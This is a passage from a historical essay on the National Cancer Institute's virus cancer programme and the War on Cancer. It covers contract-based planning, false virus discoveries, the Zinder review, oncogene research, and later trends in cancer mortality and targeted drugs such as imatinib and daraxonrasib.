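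The programme never produced the vaccine. In the same years, though, biologists working with animal tumour viruses discovered where cancer genes come from, which changed the field. Scientists and historians still disagree about whether the planning helped.

### Why a virus looked likely

The idea that viruses might cause cancer came from research on chickens. Around 1910 Peyton Rous, a pathologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, ground up a hen's tumour and used the material to pass the cancer to other birds. The material still caused tumours after he filtered out the bacteria, so he suspected a virus. According to *Avian Models for Human Carcinogenesis*, many researchers objected that infectious tumours in birds were a poor model of human cancer. Doctors could also see that patients did not catch cancer from one another.

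Experiments on mice revived interest in cancer viruses. Carl Baker, who helped plan the virus programme and directed the NCI from 1969 to 1972, dates the change to 1953 in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. That year, other laboratories confirmed that Ludwik Gross had produced leukaemia in mice with a cell-free extract. Within a few years of Gross's result, researchers had found several more leukaemia viruses in mice, as well as a mouse virus that caused 23 types of tumour in hamsters. Many virologists thought that viruses would prove to cause cancer in people too, and that a vaccine could then prevent some human cancers.

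The polio vaccine gave people at the NCI confidence. In an interview with the Cancer History Project, the historian Robin Scheffler explains that a charity-funded campaign had produced it much sooner than most experts expected. People at the NCI mentioned it all the time, and many polio virologists now needed a new problem to work on. Researchers also had a lead from human patients. The surgeon Denis Burkitt had mapped a childhood lymphoma in Africa and found that it clustered like an infectious disease, and other researchers then saw virus particles in samples of the tumour. In *Special Virus Cancer Program*, a long report for *Science*, Nicholas Wade (1971) gives this finding as the main reason for the programme's launch.

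Even so, scientists had not agreed that human cancer viruses existed. Scheffler compares the programme to a Moonshot aimed at "a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". He searched medical journals, annual reports and congressional testimony for a discovery or consensus that had justified such spending, and found neither. For every advocate there were several prominent sceptics. The standard way to prove that a microbe causes a disease is to infect a healthy host and produce the disease, and no amount of money would let researchers do that to people.

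### How the programme worked

The programme started with a special appropriation of $10 million from Congress. In an oral history in The Cancer Letter, Baker recalled that the NCI's director then asked him and a colleague, Louis Carrese, for a plan to spend it. They wrote one in three weeks with the virologist Frank Rauscher.

They adapted their planning method, which they called the Convergence Technique, from defence and space projects. Their charts used boxes joined by arrows, with labels such as "decision point" and "immunological control", to divide the development of a cancer vaccine into five phases and three subphases. Researchers would normally find a virus, prove that it caused a cancer, and only then develop a vaccine and a way to manufacture it. The NCI prepared for all these stages at once. Baker justified this on grounds of urgency, and at meetings he would count how many people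 had died of cancer in the past few minutes.

The Manhattan Project also built its factories before it had a working bomb, but its physicists knew what material the factories had to make and roughly how much. The NCI's planners didn't know which virus they would need to produce, or whether one existed.

The planners relied on contracts instead of grants because they needed people who would follow the plan. Their model was the NCI's drug-testing programme, which had spent about $330 million since 1955 under the unwritten motto "Nothing too stupid to test". The virus programme used contracts for routine jobs such as collecting tumour samples, and also for open-ended research that would have needed a grant elsewhere in the NIH. By fiscal 1971 its budget was $36 million, about 16 per cent of the NCI's appropriation, and the next year it was $49 million.

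The work was divided into eight segments, each with a chairman and a panel that reviewed contracts. In practice, three officials controlled most of the money. Rauscher estimated that Robert Manaker controlled about $9 million, Robert Huebner $7.5 million and George Todaro $6 million. By comparison, the committee that judged virology grants for the whole NIH had $6 million to award in fiscal 1971. Huebner and Todaro also ran their own laboratories and had theories to defend in the field they funded.

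Wade found that the panels were a weak check on this power. Members could vote for a contract without explanation but had to justify a vote against it in writing, and abstentions counted with the majority. Members often received the papers only on the morning of the meeting. Of the nine members of Huebner's panel, six held contracts from the programme, two worked for the NCI, and only Wallace Rowe, of another NIH institute, was independent.

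The programme did much better at supplying materials. In the early 1960s, many laboratories worked with cell cultures that were contaminated, badly stored or mislabelled, and they could not get enough virus for large experiments. The programme paid for standard stocks of viruses, cells, antibodies and animals, and began to mass-produce viruses before researchers were asking for them. One gram of a viral protein that Huebner studied cost about $1 million and was enough to raise antibodies in ten guinea pigs. Scientists who disliked contracts still tended to credit them for supplying such materials, since a grant committee would probably have refused to pay.

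### Three false discoveries

In the second half of 1971, teams with programme contracts announced three separate human cancer viruses.

The first announcement came in July 1971 from Leon Dmochowski's laboratory at the M. D. Anderson cancer centre in Houston, which had received $2.7 million from the programme since 1965. Dmochowski specialised in electron microscopy and had for years shown pictures of virus particles in tumours. His team had now found particles, which became known as ESP-1, in a culture of human cells. The timing was politically useful because the Senate passed its cancer bill that same month. Scheffler (2013), in *Political Viruses*, notes that Dmochowski became a vocal supporter of the Act. Scheffler dates the announcement to 1970, but Wade, writing only five months after it, gives July 1971.

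Other scientists needed a sample to check the claim. Huebner reportedly wrote to Baker that, with so many people dying of cancer, Dmochowski should not be allowed to keep the virus to himself. Laboratories in Huebner and Todaro's part of the programme then tested it and concluded that it was a mouse virus that had contaminated the human cells. Another virologist had once reminded Dmochowski at a conference that particles under an electron microscope carry no labels. A picture can show that a culture contains a virus, but not whether the virus came from the patient or from somewhere else in the laboratory.

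By December, independent tests had made it less certain that ESP-1 was a mouse virus, but scientists later decided that it was a laboratory artefact after all. The NCI had introduced quality controls in the early 1960s to deal with this kind of contamination. Baker describes the problem as largely solved within a few years, but the dispute over ESP-1 suggests that it was not.

The other two claims came in December 1971. A team at the University of Southern California had grown human cancer cells in cats and reported a human virus, which its rivals said was a cat virus. A team at Georgetown University, whose contract came from another part of the programme, responded directly by announcing its own discovery at the same time. Neither team had yet published its evidence. The programme had planned five phases of vaccine development, but its managers had not set the minimum evidence a contractor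 needed before announcing a human cancer virus.

Chemical tests for viruses then produced more false positives. Many came from the laboratory of Sol Spiegelman, the critic of the Moon landing comparison, who held an $800,000 contract from the virus programme. His team detected what looked like an enzyme found in tumour viruses in several human cancers. Gallo and Tagaya (2022) write in *Reflections on Some of the Exceptional Features of HTLV-1 and HTLV-1 Research* that the signal came from an enzyme in the cell's own mitochondria, the structures that supply it with energy. Robert Gallo, who worked at the NCI and competed with Spiegelman, had helped to show this in the early 1970s. Spiegelman was right that cancer research lacked a theory, and without one even a capable scientist like him could easily misread his results.

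### The Zinder review

In 1973, after growing complaints from scientists, the National Cancer Advisory Board appointed a committee led by the geneticist Norton Zinder to review the programme. The other eight members were James Darnell, Vittorio Defendi, Robert Good, Keith Porter, James Price, Aaron Shatkin, Chandler Stetson and Wallace Rowe, who had been the one independent voice on Huebner's panel.

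The committee reported in March 1974. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, it called the case for studying viruses in human cancer "well founded" and thought a viral cause for some cancers probable. It objected to how much of the programme's money went through a few officials and a small circle of contractors, but not to the programme's aim or cost. The amounts it compared are below, with averages calculated from them.

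| Source of support | Spending | Awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH virology grants | $120 million | 2,000 | $60,000 |
| NCI virology grants outside the programme | $7 million | 100 | $70,000 |
| Virus programme contracts | $42 million | 131 | $321,000 |

The grant figures are for fiscal 1972. The Cancer Letter gives the same year for the contracts, but the NCI's reply to the report gives fiscal 1973.

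The committee found that most contract reviewers also held generous contracts, and that new reviewers tended to become contractors. Until June 1973, contractors had often sat on the review committee for their own work. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, and the investigating committee partly blamed this for the poor quality of some of the research. It also said the programme's direct targets had become "fuzzy" since 1964 while its funds kept growing, so that the programme had become "an end in itself".

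It mainly recommended ending every existing contract over the next three years and opening the programme to proposals from anyone, including the current contractors. About five new review groups would judge the proposals. Each group's chairman and most of its members would come from outside the NCI, and at first most members would also be people not already in the programme. The groups could refuse a proposal or cut its budget, and officials could overrule them only with a stated reason. The committee also wanted NCI staff to stop writing contracts that used other laboratories to support their own research. It wanted the programme to keep supplying viruses, cells and animals, but to all good scientists, since some had been unable to get them simply because they were not in the programme.

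The Advisory Board adopted the recommendations as its policy and asked four of its members, led by Harold Amos, to see that the NCI carried them out. In June the programme's managers sent a long reply, which the Cancer History Project has republished. They pointed out that the 131 contracts supported about 600 professional scientists and 230 trainees, whose work had led to 1,183 publications in fiscal 1972. This is a fair answer to part of the criticism. The contracts came to $70,000 per professional, the same as the average NCI virology grant, so the money was less concentrated than the number of contracts suggests. But these figures don't address the committee's objection to who chose the work.

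The managers said that fourteen people voted on each proposal by secret ballot and that outsiders now had real power on the review panels. This does not contradict what Wade found in 1971, because the managers were describing the procedures of 1974, after the worst conflicts of interest had ended. They also promised a new advisory committee and a pool of 60 reviewers, with outsiders in the majority at every meeting. But they would not give up contracts, arguing that Congress had told the NCI to find out whether viruses cause human cancer and how to prevent it, and that the government can only specify the work it wants through a contract.

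The most serious disagreement was about whether the science had been ready. The committee thought the programme had assumed that biologists already knew enough about tumour viruses to control virus-induced cancer fairly soon, and called this assumption "destructive". The managers replied that they had never expected a quick solution. This is hard to accept in full, since they had planned for a vaccine from the beginning. A virologist close to the programme had told Wade that the heads of the NIH could no longer take a long view because they had tried so hard to persuade Congress that "everything was ready".

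### Reverse transcriptase and the origin of cancer genes

By the time of the review, the field's most important recent discovery had already come from outside the programme. Cells keep their genes as DNA and copy them into RNA to make proteins. Rous's chicken virus carries its genes as RNA, yet the cells it infects become permanently cancerous and pass the change on. Howard Temin at the University of Wisconsin proposed that the infected cell copies the viral RNA into DNA and adds it to its own chromosomes. Most biologists doubted this because no known enzyme could do the copying. In 1970 Temin and Satoshi Mizutani, and separately David Baltimore, found the enzyme, called reverse transcriptase, inside virus particles.

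The programme was not funding Temin or Baltimore at the time, and opponents of state direction used the discovery to argue for leaving scientists alone. But the programme had supplied Baltimore's virus, and it then gave $4.5 million worth of virus to researchers who wanted to study the enzyme. Its managers claimed that this work would otherwise have taken ten years. A leading scientist in the field told Wade that "all this terrible work appeared" because the virus was free.

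Reverse transcriptase soon helped answer a question raised inside the NCI. In 1969 Huebner and Todaro had proposed that all our cells inherit the genes of an ancient virus, which are normally switched off. These included the oncogene, a gene that can drive a cell towards cancer. *Kirsten Ras oncogene* explains that they thought chemicals, radiation or ageing could activate it. Their theory accounted for cancers in mice that had never caught a virus, and explained why so many different things seem to cause cancer.

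Testing the theory meant finding out where a cancer gene comes from. Rous's virus was the best place to look, because a single gene, later named *src*, makes cells cancerous and the virus does not need it to multiply. Peter Vogt had isolated a variant that had lost *src* but could still reproduce. Vogt (2026), in *Cancer Genes*, and Varmus (2017), in *How Tumor Virology Evolved into Cancer Biology and Transformed Oncology*, both describe the experiment that followed. Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop's group in San Francisco carried it out with Vogt and published it in 1976:

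1. They used reverse transcriptase to copy the RNA of the cancer-causing virus into radioactive single strands of DNA.
2. They mixed these strands with RNA from Vogt's variant. Strands with matching sequences stick together, so the copies of every gene that the two viruses shared paired up. The unpaired strands that remained were copies of *src*.
3. They mixed the *src* strands with DNA from healthy chicken cells that the virus had never infected. The strands found a match, so the gene was already there.

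They also found it in other birds, including ducks, quail and emus. The match was weaker in species more distantly related to the chicken, as expected if birds had inherited the gene from a common ancestor. In 1978 the group reported the gene in mammals. Later studies showed that it had the structure of an ordinary animal gene and was not part of an inherited virus. Rous's virus had picked it up from a chicken cell.

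Huebner and Todaro were right that healthy cells carry genes that can cause cancer, but wrong that those genes came from a virus. The genes are the cell's own, and chemicals, radiation, viruses and inherited faults can all damage or disturb them. This finding settled much of the confusion in 1971 about what causes cancer. By the mid-1980s biologists had found altered versions of several of these genes in human tumours, and some later became drug targets.

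### The human virus and the tools for HIV

The programme was also right that some viruses cause cancer in people. According to MIT News, viruses account for about one in six cases. But several different viruses are responsible, they work in different ways, and researchers discovered the first human virus of the kind found in mice and chickens only after the programme had ended.

Gallo found HTLV-1, a virus that causes a rare leukaemia, by questioning an assumption that other researchers had taken from animals. The well-studied animal viruses multiply to high levels when they cause disease, so people expected a human one to be easy to see. Because the search had failed, Gallo thought a human virus must be scarce, and perhaps active only in bursts. In 1970 he began to develop a test for reverse transcriptase as a sign of a hidden virus, and he eventually made it a thousand times more sensitive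 than an electron microscope. His group also discovered interleukin-2, which keeps a type of human white blood cell growing long enough to be tested many times. They used these tools to find HTLV-1, which they reported in 1980.

The *Journal of Virology* immediately rejected their first major paper. Gallo and Tagaya recall the editor's view that everyone knew there were no human viruses of this type. They attribute this attitude partly to the programme's long, unsuccessful search and to earlier false claims of discovery, which had made scientists slower to believe in a real virus.

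Doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, and the experience with HTLV-1 led Gallo and others to suspect a similar virus. The enzyme test and the method of growing white blood cells were essential to their work on HIV. Gallo's group belonged to the NCI, so the government's cancer budget paid for much of this, although a biotechnology company also helped to develop materials for the test. Baker quotes the NCI geneticist Stephen O'Brien, who credited the virus programme's funding with producing the knowledge that let scientists recognise AIDS as a viral disease and understand it.

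Meanwhile, work outside the programme was leading to a vaccine against a cancer-causing virus. Scheffler describes a meeting that the NCI's director called in 1978, where Baltimore argued with Baruch Blumberg, the discoverer of the hepatitis B virus, which researchers had begun to link to liver cancer. Baltimore thought they had to understand how the virus caused cancer before a vaccine would make sense. Blumberg answered that people develop vaccines without knowing that kind of thing all the time. In Scheffler's paraphrase, Baltimore replied that even preventing every case of liver cancer in Africa would not fulfil the NCI's duty to deal with cancer in America. Hepatitis B vaccination has since become one of the world's most effective ways to prevent cancer. A cancer vaccine had been the programme's goal for fourteen years, but its advisers did not recognise this one as the success they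 were looking for.

### Did planning help?

Many academic virologists thought in 1971 that the field was advancing in spite of the programme. One told Wade that without the contract work "we would be almost as far along". Another said that grants could have paid for the same results at a sixth to a tenth of the cost. Nobody can test these estimates, which came from anonymous scientists who generally preferred grants to contracts and were speaking five years before the *src* result. Still, the discovery of reverse transcriptase supports them, and so does Varmus's story. He became interested in tumour viruses through a lecture course that covered Temin's theory. He studied them to find cancer genes and was never convinced that most human cancers were infectious.

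Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, argue that the oncogene theory was a product of the search for cancer viruses, though historians have usually described it as a radical break with that search. The NCI's scientist-administrators had to do work that made sense as science and also led towards a public health result. When the search for a human virus stalled, they treated this as a problem of both experiment and administration, and they built a national network of contract laboratories and supplies to overcome it. According to Scheffler and Aviles, working towards a vaccine in this way changed the programme's ideas and experiments until they undermined its founding belief that viruses cause cancer.

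Huebner's career supports part of this argument. He co-authored the theory and was also a manager of the programme, so he could direct millions of dollars to research on it. In 1971 virologists complained that his contracts seemed designed almost entirely to support his own ideas. That was a fault in how the programme judged research, but it also brought the idea of an inherited cancer gene to the attention of everyone in the field, including the people who corrected it. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, told the NCI's director, Vincent DeVita, in 1982 that the public was unfair to regard the programme as a failure, because the cancer genes in animal viruses were turning out to have human counterparts.

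It is harder to show that the programme produced the *src* experiment itself. MIT News describes the discovery of oncogenes as a direct result of the NCI's funding, which is reasonable for the field the money built up. Working out how much of this one experiment the programme paid for would mean tracing the grants and contracts behind it. The experiment depended on Vogt's variant virus and an enzyme that scientists outside the programme had discovered. The collaboration also owed much to an informal group of West Coast laboratories that met every few months to discuss their results.

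The strongest evidence for planning is the programme's supply of research materials. Wade, the Zinder committee and Baker disagreed about most things, but all three thought the programme had provided materials that grants would not have paid for. Managers could plan this work well because they knew what a clean stock of virus was, how much they had and who needed more. They had no such knowledge about a human cancer virus. Scientists could also use the viruses and cells the programme paid for to test ideas that the planners had not thought of, and these materials remained useful when the original theory turned out to be wrong.

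## Did the War on Cancer fail?

Like its virus programme, the wider War on Cancer missed its best-known target, a general cure by 1976, and there is still no such cure. Whether it failed by other standards depends on the measure and the period. The American death rate from cancer rose for about twenty years after the Act, and has been falling for more than thirty years since then.

### Measuring progress by the death rate

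Cancer killed about 331,000 Americans in 1970 and 613,352 in 2023. The population grew by almost two thirds in that time, but deaths per 100,000 people still rose, from about 160 to 183.

This does not mean that people of any given age became more likely to die of cancer. Cancer mostly kills older people, and the population had aged. Suppose that cancer kills 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 each year and 1,000 of every 100,000 people over 65. If a tenth of the population is over 65, roughly the American share in 1970, the overall death rate is 145 per 100,000. If the share is 18 per cent, as it was in 2023, the rate is 221, even though the risk at each age is the same.

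Statisticians remove this effect by calculating an age-adjusted rate:

adjusted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the death rate in one age group, and each w is that group's share of a fixed standard population. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues), the American Cancer Society's latest annual report, uses 20 age groups and the US population of 2000. Other studies use a different standard population, so their rates are not directly comparable with these.

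Five-year survival, adjusted for other causes of death, rose from 49 per cent of patients in the mid-1970s to 70 per cent of those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. But earlier diagnosis can raise this figure without helping anyone. If a scan finds a tumour three years before it would have caused symptoms, and the patient dies on the same day he would have anyway, his recorded survival is three years longer. Scans also find tumours that would never have done any harm, and the people who have them count as survivors. The death rate is a better test of treatment because it avoids most of these problems.

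| Year | Age-adjusted cancer deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 199 |
| 1991 (peak) | 215 |
| 2019 | 146 |
| 2023 | 141 |

The figures up to 2019 come from *Progress Against Cancer Mortality* (Kratzer, Siegel and colleagues, 2021), as reported by UPI (2021), and the last figure comes from Siegel and colleagues. The cancer death rate in 2023 was 34 per cent below its peak and 29 per cent below its level when Nixon signed the Act. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the fall since the peak has prevented 4.8 million deaths. They applied the peak year's death rate for each age group to the population of each later year, then subtracted the deaths that actually occurred.

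The cancer death rate is falling so slowly that the decline is easy to miss. Between 2022 and 2023 the age-adjusted rate dropped by 1.5 per cent, but 4,981 more people died of cancer because the population was larger and older. In *Winning the War on Cancer Imperceptibly*, Boscoe recalls that even at a World Oncology Forum, most of the researchers and clinicians thought the war was not being won.

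### The case that the war was being lost

The most influential criticism appeared in 1986, while the cancer death rate was still rising. John Bailar, a statistician at Harvard, and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa published *Progress against cancer* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined deaths, new cases and survival from 1950 to 1982 and argued that the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined was the best single measure of progress. By their figures, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned*, that rate rose 9 per cent, from 170.2 per 100,000 in 1962 to 185.1 in 1982. Bailar and Smith acknowledged progress against several uncommon cancers and in relieving symptoms, but concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer". They wanted more of the effort to go into prevention.

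Peter Greenwald, who ran the NCI's prevention division, replied that the war was neither won nor lost and that no single statistic could sum up so many programmes. A rise in lung cancer can indeed cancel out gains against other cancers in an overall rate. But the NCI's own plan included reducing deaths as part of its goal, so Bailar and Smith's test was fair.

The NCI had also set itself the much harder target of cutting cancer deaths by as much as half between 1985 and 2000, partly by reducing smoking, according to *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* (Kaluzny and O'Brien, 2020). The trends that Siegel and colleagues report imply that the death rate in 2000 was only about 6 per cent lower than in 1985.

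Bailar returned to the question with Heather Gornik, a medical student, in *Cancer Undefeated* (1997). They calculated death rates from all cancer deaths recorded from 1970 to 1994, adjusted to the 1990 US population. The rate rose 6 per cent over the period, from 189.6 to 200.9 per 100,000, although it began to fall after 1991. In 1986, Bailar had called the years of effort on treatment a "qualified failure". The University of Chicago Chronicle (1997) reports that he and Gornik saw little reason to change that conclusion.

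The National Cancer Institute replied that the cancer death rate had recently fallen by more than Bailar and Gornik reported. They had found a drop of 1 per cent between 1991 and 1994, while the institute calculated 2.6 per cent between 1991 and 1995. The institute had included an extra year of preliminary data and adjusted its rates to the 1970 population, which was younger than the one Bailar and Gornik used and so gave more weight to younger patients. In *The Impact of the National Cancer Act*, the institute's director, Samuel Broder, had written in 1991 that deaths were falling among people under 65 but that there was less progress among older people. Both calculations could therefore be correct.

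Bailar and Gornik's recommendation was less well supported than their statistics. Bailar suggested in an interview that two thirds of the NCI's budget should go to prevention, but he called the figure a "rubber number" when The Cancer Letter asked where it came from.

Their evidence showed that the mission had not reduced the death rate in its first twenty years, but not that the work of those years would never reduce it. Smoking had been declining since the mid-1960s, yet men's death rate from lung cancer did not peak until 1990. The 1997 paper came out six years into a long decline in the overall cancer death rate, when the drop was still too small to seem important.

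### What brought the rate down

Siegel and colleagues attribute the fall since 1991 mainly to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The mix differs by cancer type. Their published rates and trends allow a rough estimate of how much each cancer contributed to the overall fall.

Lung cancer contributed the most to the fall in cancer death rates. Smoking causes about 85 per cent of cases, and the share of American adults who smoke dropped from 42 per cent in 1964 to 11 per cent in 2023. Since 1990, men's death rate from lung cancer has fallen from about 89 to 34 per 100,000. This accounts for nearly half of the fall in their death rate from all cancers, from about 280 to 165. Women took up smoking later and were slower to give it up, and lung cancer accounts for only about a quarter of the smaller fall in their cancer death rate.

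These proportions only approximate the effect of smoking. Over the last decade deaths from lung cancer have fallen faster than new cases, because doctors find some tumours earlier and have better drugs. On the other hand, people who stopped smoking also avoided cancers of the mouth and bladder. Even so, the largest single gain came mainly from something doctors knew before the Act, that cigarettes cause lung cancer. The public health critics of 1971 were right that the country could save many lives with existing knowledge. The American Cancer Society attributes some of the decline in smoking to cigarette taxes and smoke-free laws. The NCI ran a tobacco programme in the 1980s, but Kaluzny and O'Brien judge the effort behind its objectives too small to have affected smoking much.

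Treatment played a larger part in reducing breast cancer deaths. The death rate fell by 44 per cent between 1989 and 2023, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the fall in women's cancer deaths. Siegel and colleagues cite a study in which treatment was responsible for three quarters of this progress and screening for the rest. If that split holds for their estimate of 546,000 deaths avoided, treatment prevented about 410,000 and screening about 136,000.

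Screening has worked well for some cancers and poorly for others. A large NCI trial that began in the early 1990s found that screening reduced deaths from bowel cancer by 26 per cent but had no significant effect on deaths from prostate, lung or ovarian cancer. Later studies of a different lung scan found a benefit, but only 18 per cent of the people eligible for it in 2022 had been scanned in the past year. Outcomes for some cancers have not improved, and the death rate from womb cancer has risen for 26 years.

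Treatment has recently become more important. Another study cited by Siegel and colleagues estimates that better survival at each stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019. Since the mid-1990s, five-year survival has risen from 2 to 10 per cent for lung cancer that has spread, and from 16 to 35 per cent for melanoma that has spread. Siegel and colleagues credit these gains to decades of basic research and clinical trials. Their employer, the American Cancer Society, campaigned for the Act, and they argue against cuts to research in their report. This interest affects only how they explain the trend, because the death rates come from death certificates.

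### From an abnormal chromosome to imatinib

Some of the new drugs came directly from research on how cancer works. The best-known example is imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer.

In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford, working in Philadelphia, noticed an unusually small chromosome in the cancer cells of patients with chronic myeloid leukemia. The Philadelphia chromosome, as it became known, was the first genetic abnormality consistently linked to a human cancer, but researchers did not know what it did or whether it caused the disease.

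In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces. By the mid-1980s other researchers had found that the exchange joins two genes, *BCR* and *ABL*. Biologists already knew *ABL* from a virus that causes leukaemia in mice. The joined gene makes a tyrosine kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate to other proteins, passing on signals to grow. The normal ABL enzyme switches on and off, but the joined version stays on, so the cells keep multiplying.

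Research on tumour viruses had prepared the way for this discovery. The *src* gene of Rous's chicken virus makes an enzyme of the same type, which was the first tyrosine kinase discovered, according to *Kirsten Ras oncogene*. Chemists at a Swiss drug company, now part of Novartis, developed imatinib to block the overactive enzyme. Trials in patients began in 1998, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in May 2001.

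In the mid-1970s, 22 per cent of patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia lived at least five years after diagnosis. The figure is now 70 per cent, and most patients can expect an almost normal lifespan. This has little effect on national statistics, because fewer than one in 200 new cancers is of this type.

### From a mouse tumour virus to a pancreatic cancer drug

Work on the *RAS* genes began just as early and took far longer. Jennifer Harvey in London (1964) and Werner Kirsten in Chicago (1967) passed mouse leukaemia viruses through rats and obtained new viruses that caused solid tumours. Each new virus had picked up a gene from the rats, as Rous's virus had from a chicken. These genes became known as *HRAS* and *KRAS*.

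Biologists could not identify the genes in the viruses' complicated genomes until they had copied the viral DNA in bacteria and sequenced it, in 1981 and 1982. Safety rules for genetic engineering had slowed them down. One team copied the Harvey virus in a maximum-containment laboratory, and another copied the Kirsten virus only after the NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978.

Meanwhile Robert Weinberg's laboratory and several others were putting DNA fragments from human cancer cells into mouse cells that behaved normally, and looking for fragments that made the mouse cells cancerous. In 1982 and 1983 researchers found that some of these fragments contained mutated versions of the viruses' *RAS* genes. These were the first oncogenes identified in human cancers.

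The RAS protein works as a switch that is on when it holds a small molecule called GTP and off once it has broken the GTP down. Cancer-causing mutations tend to leave it on. They occur in more than 90 per cent of cases of the main type of pancreatic cancer, so RAS was an obvious target for researchers. But RAS holds GTP too tightly for a drug to push it out easily, and chemists couldn't find another good place on the protein's smooth surface for a drug to attach.

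Doctors first used the discovery to decide which patients should not receive a particular drug. In 2007 European regulators approved the antibody panitumumab for advanced bowel cancer, but only for patients without a *KRAS* mutation, because mutations made it less effective. Drugs that directly block one mutated form of KRAS reached lung cancer patients in 2021 and bowel cancer patients later. That form is rare in pancreatic tumours, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *FDA approves first RAS-targeted therapy for metastatic pancreatic cancer*.

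Revolution Medicines' drug daraxonrasib works on many forms of RAS. It attaches to another protein, and the pair then binds to RAS while RAS is switched on. Its phase III trial, the large comparison that usually precedes approval, enrolled 500 patients whose pancreatic cancer had spread and worsened after an earlier treatment. Half took daraxonrasib, and the other half received chemotherapy chosen by their doctors. Researchers presented the results on 31 May 2026, according to the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *RAS(ON) Inhibitor Doubles Median Overall Survival* (2026).

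Targeted Oncology's *Daraxonrasib Nearly Doubles OS vs Chemotherapy in Metastatic PDAC* (2026) reports that, among patients with the most common group of *RAS* mutations, median survival was 13.2 months with daraxonrasib and 6.6 months with chemotherapy. Results for all patients were similar. The hazard ratio was 0.40, meaning that over the trial patients taking the drug died at about 40 per cent of the rate of those on chemotherapy. The investigators had planned the trial around a much smaller benefit, a ratio of 0.70, according to the RAS Initiative, an NCI research effort. The FDA approved the drug on 26 August, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma*.

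Patients and doctors knew who was taking which treatment. This can bias reports of symptoms but hardly affects a count of deaths, so the gain is convincing. The drug is not a cure, though. Within 7.3 months, half of the patients taking it had died or their cancer had grown again.

| | Chronic myeloid leukaemia | *RAS* and pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
| First clue | 1960 | 1964 |
| Faulty gene found in human cancer | about 1985 | 1982–83 |
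| Drug approved or shown to work in a large trial | 2001 | 2026 |
| Years from first clue to drug | 41 | 62 |
| Years from human gene to drug | about 16 | 43 to 44 |

No plan drawn up in 1971 could have produced either drug by 1976, because nobody yet knew what the drugs had to block. This supports Spiegelman and Marston's claim that the missing ingredient was basic knowledge. *RAS* also shows that much work can remain after researchers find the cause. They knew the right target for more than forty years before they had a drug that helped pancreatic cancer patients live much longer.

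These delays are not typical of cancer research, because both examples come from the minority of ideas that eventually worked. An abnormal gene that has never led to a drug has no end date, so its delay can't be calculated.

### Childhood leukaemia

Childhood leukaemia is the strongest evidence against the claim that understanding must come before treatment. In the early 1940s almost every child with acute leukaemia died within months. Today 89 per cent of children with leukaemia are alive five years after diagnosis, as are 92 per cent of those with the most common type. Doctors achieved most of this gain by improving combinations of older drugs, without knowing what causes most cases.

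They could do so partly because leukaemia is easy to measure. A sample of blood or bone marrow shows how many cancer cells remain, so doctors could often see within weeks whether a drug was working. A tumour deep in the lung or bowel was much harder to follow, especially before modern scanners.

Leukaemia also returned quickly, which made trials short. In a trial that began in 1959, doctors used a steroid to bring leukaemia patients into remission, then gave some of them mercaptopurine and others a placebo. Within about a year, and with only 42 patients, they found that remissions lasted around three times as long with the drug. A similar trial in early breast cancer needs many more patients and years of waiting, because most patients will not relapse soon even without the new treatment.

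Above all, doctors already had several drugs that worked for a while. Farber's early remissions ended because some cells survived the drug and multiplied again. Combining drugs makes this less likely. Suppose a child has a trillion leukaemia cells and one in a million can survive a given drug. That drug alone leaves a million cells alive. If a second drug is equally effective, and resistance to one gives no protection against the other, the two together leave about one cell.

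In the early 1960s doctors at the NCI began giving children with leukaemia four drugs together. Donald Pinkel's group at St Jude hospital in Memphis then added treatment of the brain and spinal fluid, where leukaemia cells had survived the drugs. About half of the children who started this treatment in the late 1960s became long-term survivors. By the mid-1970s five-year survival for children with leukaemia had reached 50 per cent nationally, and decades of further trials raised it to its present level.

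These doctors knew that Farber's drug interfered with folic acid, which dividing cells need to make DNA, and they tested ideas about doses in mice. They understood how the drugs killed cells well enough to improve the treatment, but they could not explain why the cells had become cancerous. Engineers had fixed the F-1 rocket engine with a similarly partial understanding.

The method had limits even in leukaemia. Among children with acute myeloid leukaemia, a less common type, five-year survival is 70 per cent. Adults do much worse. Siegel and colleagues expect about 22,700 new cases of this type and 11,500 deaths in 2026, nearly all of them in adults. The treatments also do lasting damage. One study found that nearly one in six survivors of childhood cancer had a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event by age 50, compared with fewer than one in a hundred other people.

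Some of the success also came before the Act. Jonathan Rhoads, who chaired the National Cancer Advisory Board in the 1970s, wrote in 1991 that much of the progress in leukaemia and Hodgkin's disease came just before the Act and had created much of the enthusiasm for it. Drugs later worked on testicular cancer too, and Rhoads credits platinum-based drugs with transforming its treatment, but most common solid tumours did not respond nearly as well.

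### The defenders and the critics

Vincent DeVita, who directed the NCI from 1980 to 1988 and had helped develop drug combinations for Hodgkin's disease, made the strongest claim for the Act. In a 2005 interview quoted in the National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971*, he said that "every benchmark of the mandate has been hit". He pointed out that the Act had supported basic research generously and set up a system of clinical trials. He also said that new cases and deaths had fallen every year since 1990.

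DeVita is broadly right about deaths but wrong about new cases. Siegel and colleagues show that the rate of new cancers in women has risen slowly since 1978. The rate in men fell after the early 1990s, but it had first risen sharply because a new blood test found many prostate cancers that had caused no symptoms. For both sexes together, the rate rose by 1 per cent a year between 1998 and 2001. The NCI's plan had aimed to reduce new cases as well as deaths, so it missed at least one important goal.

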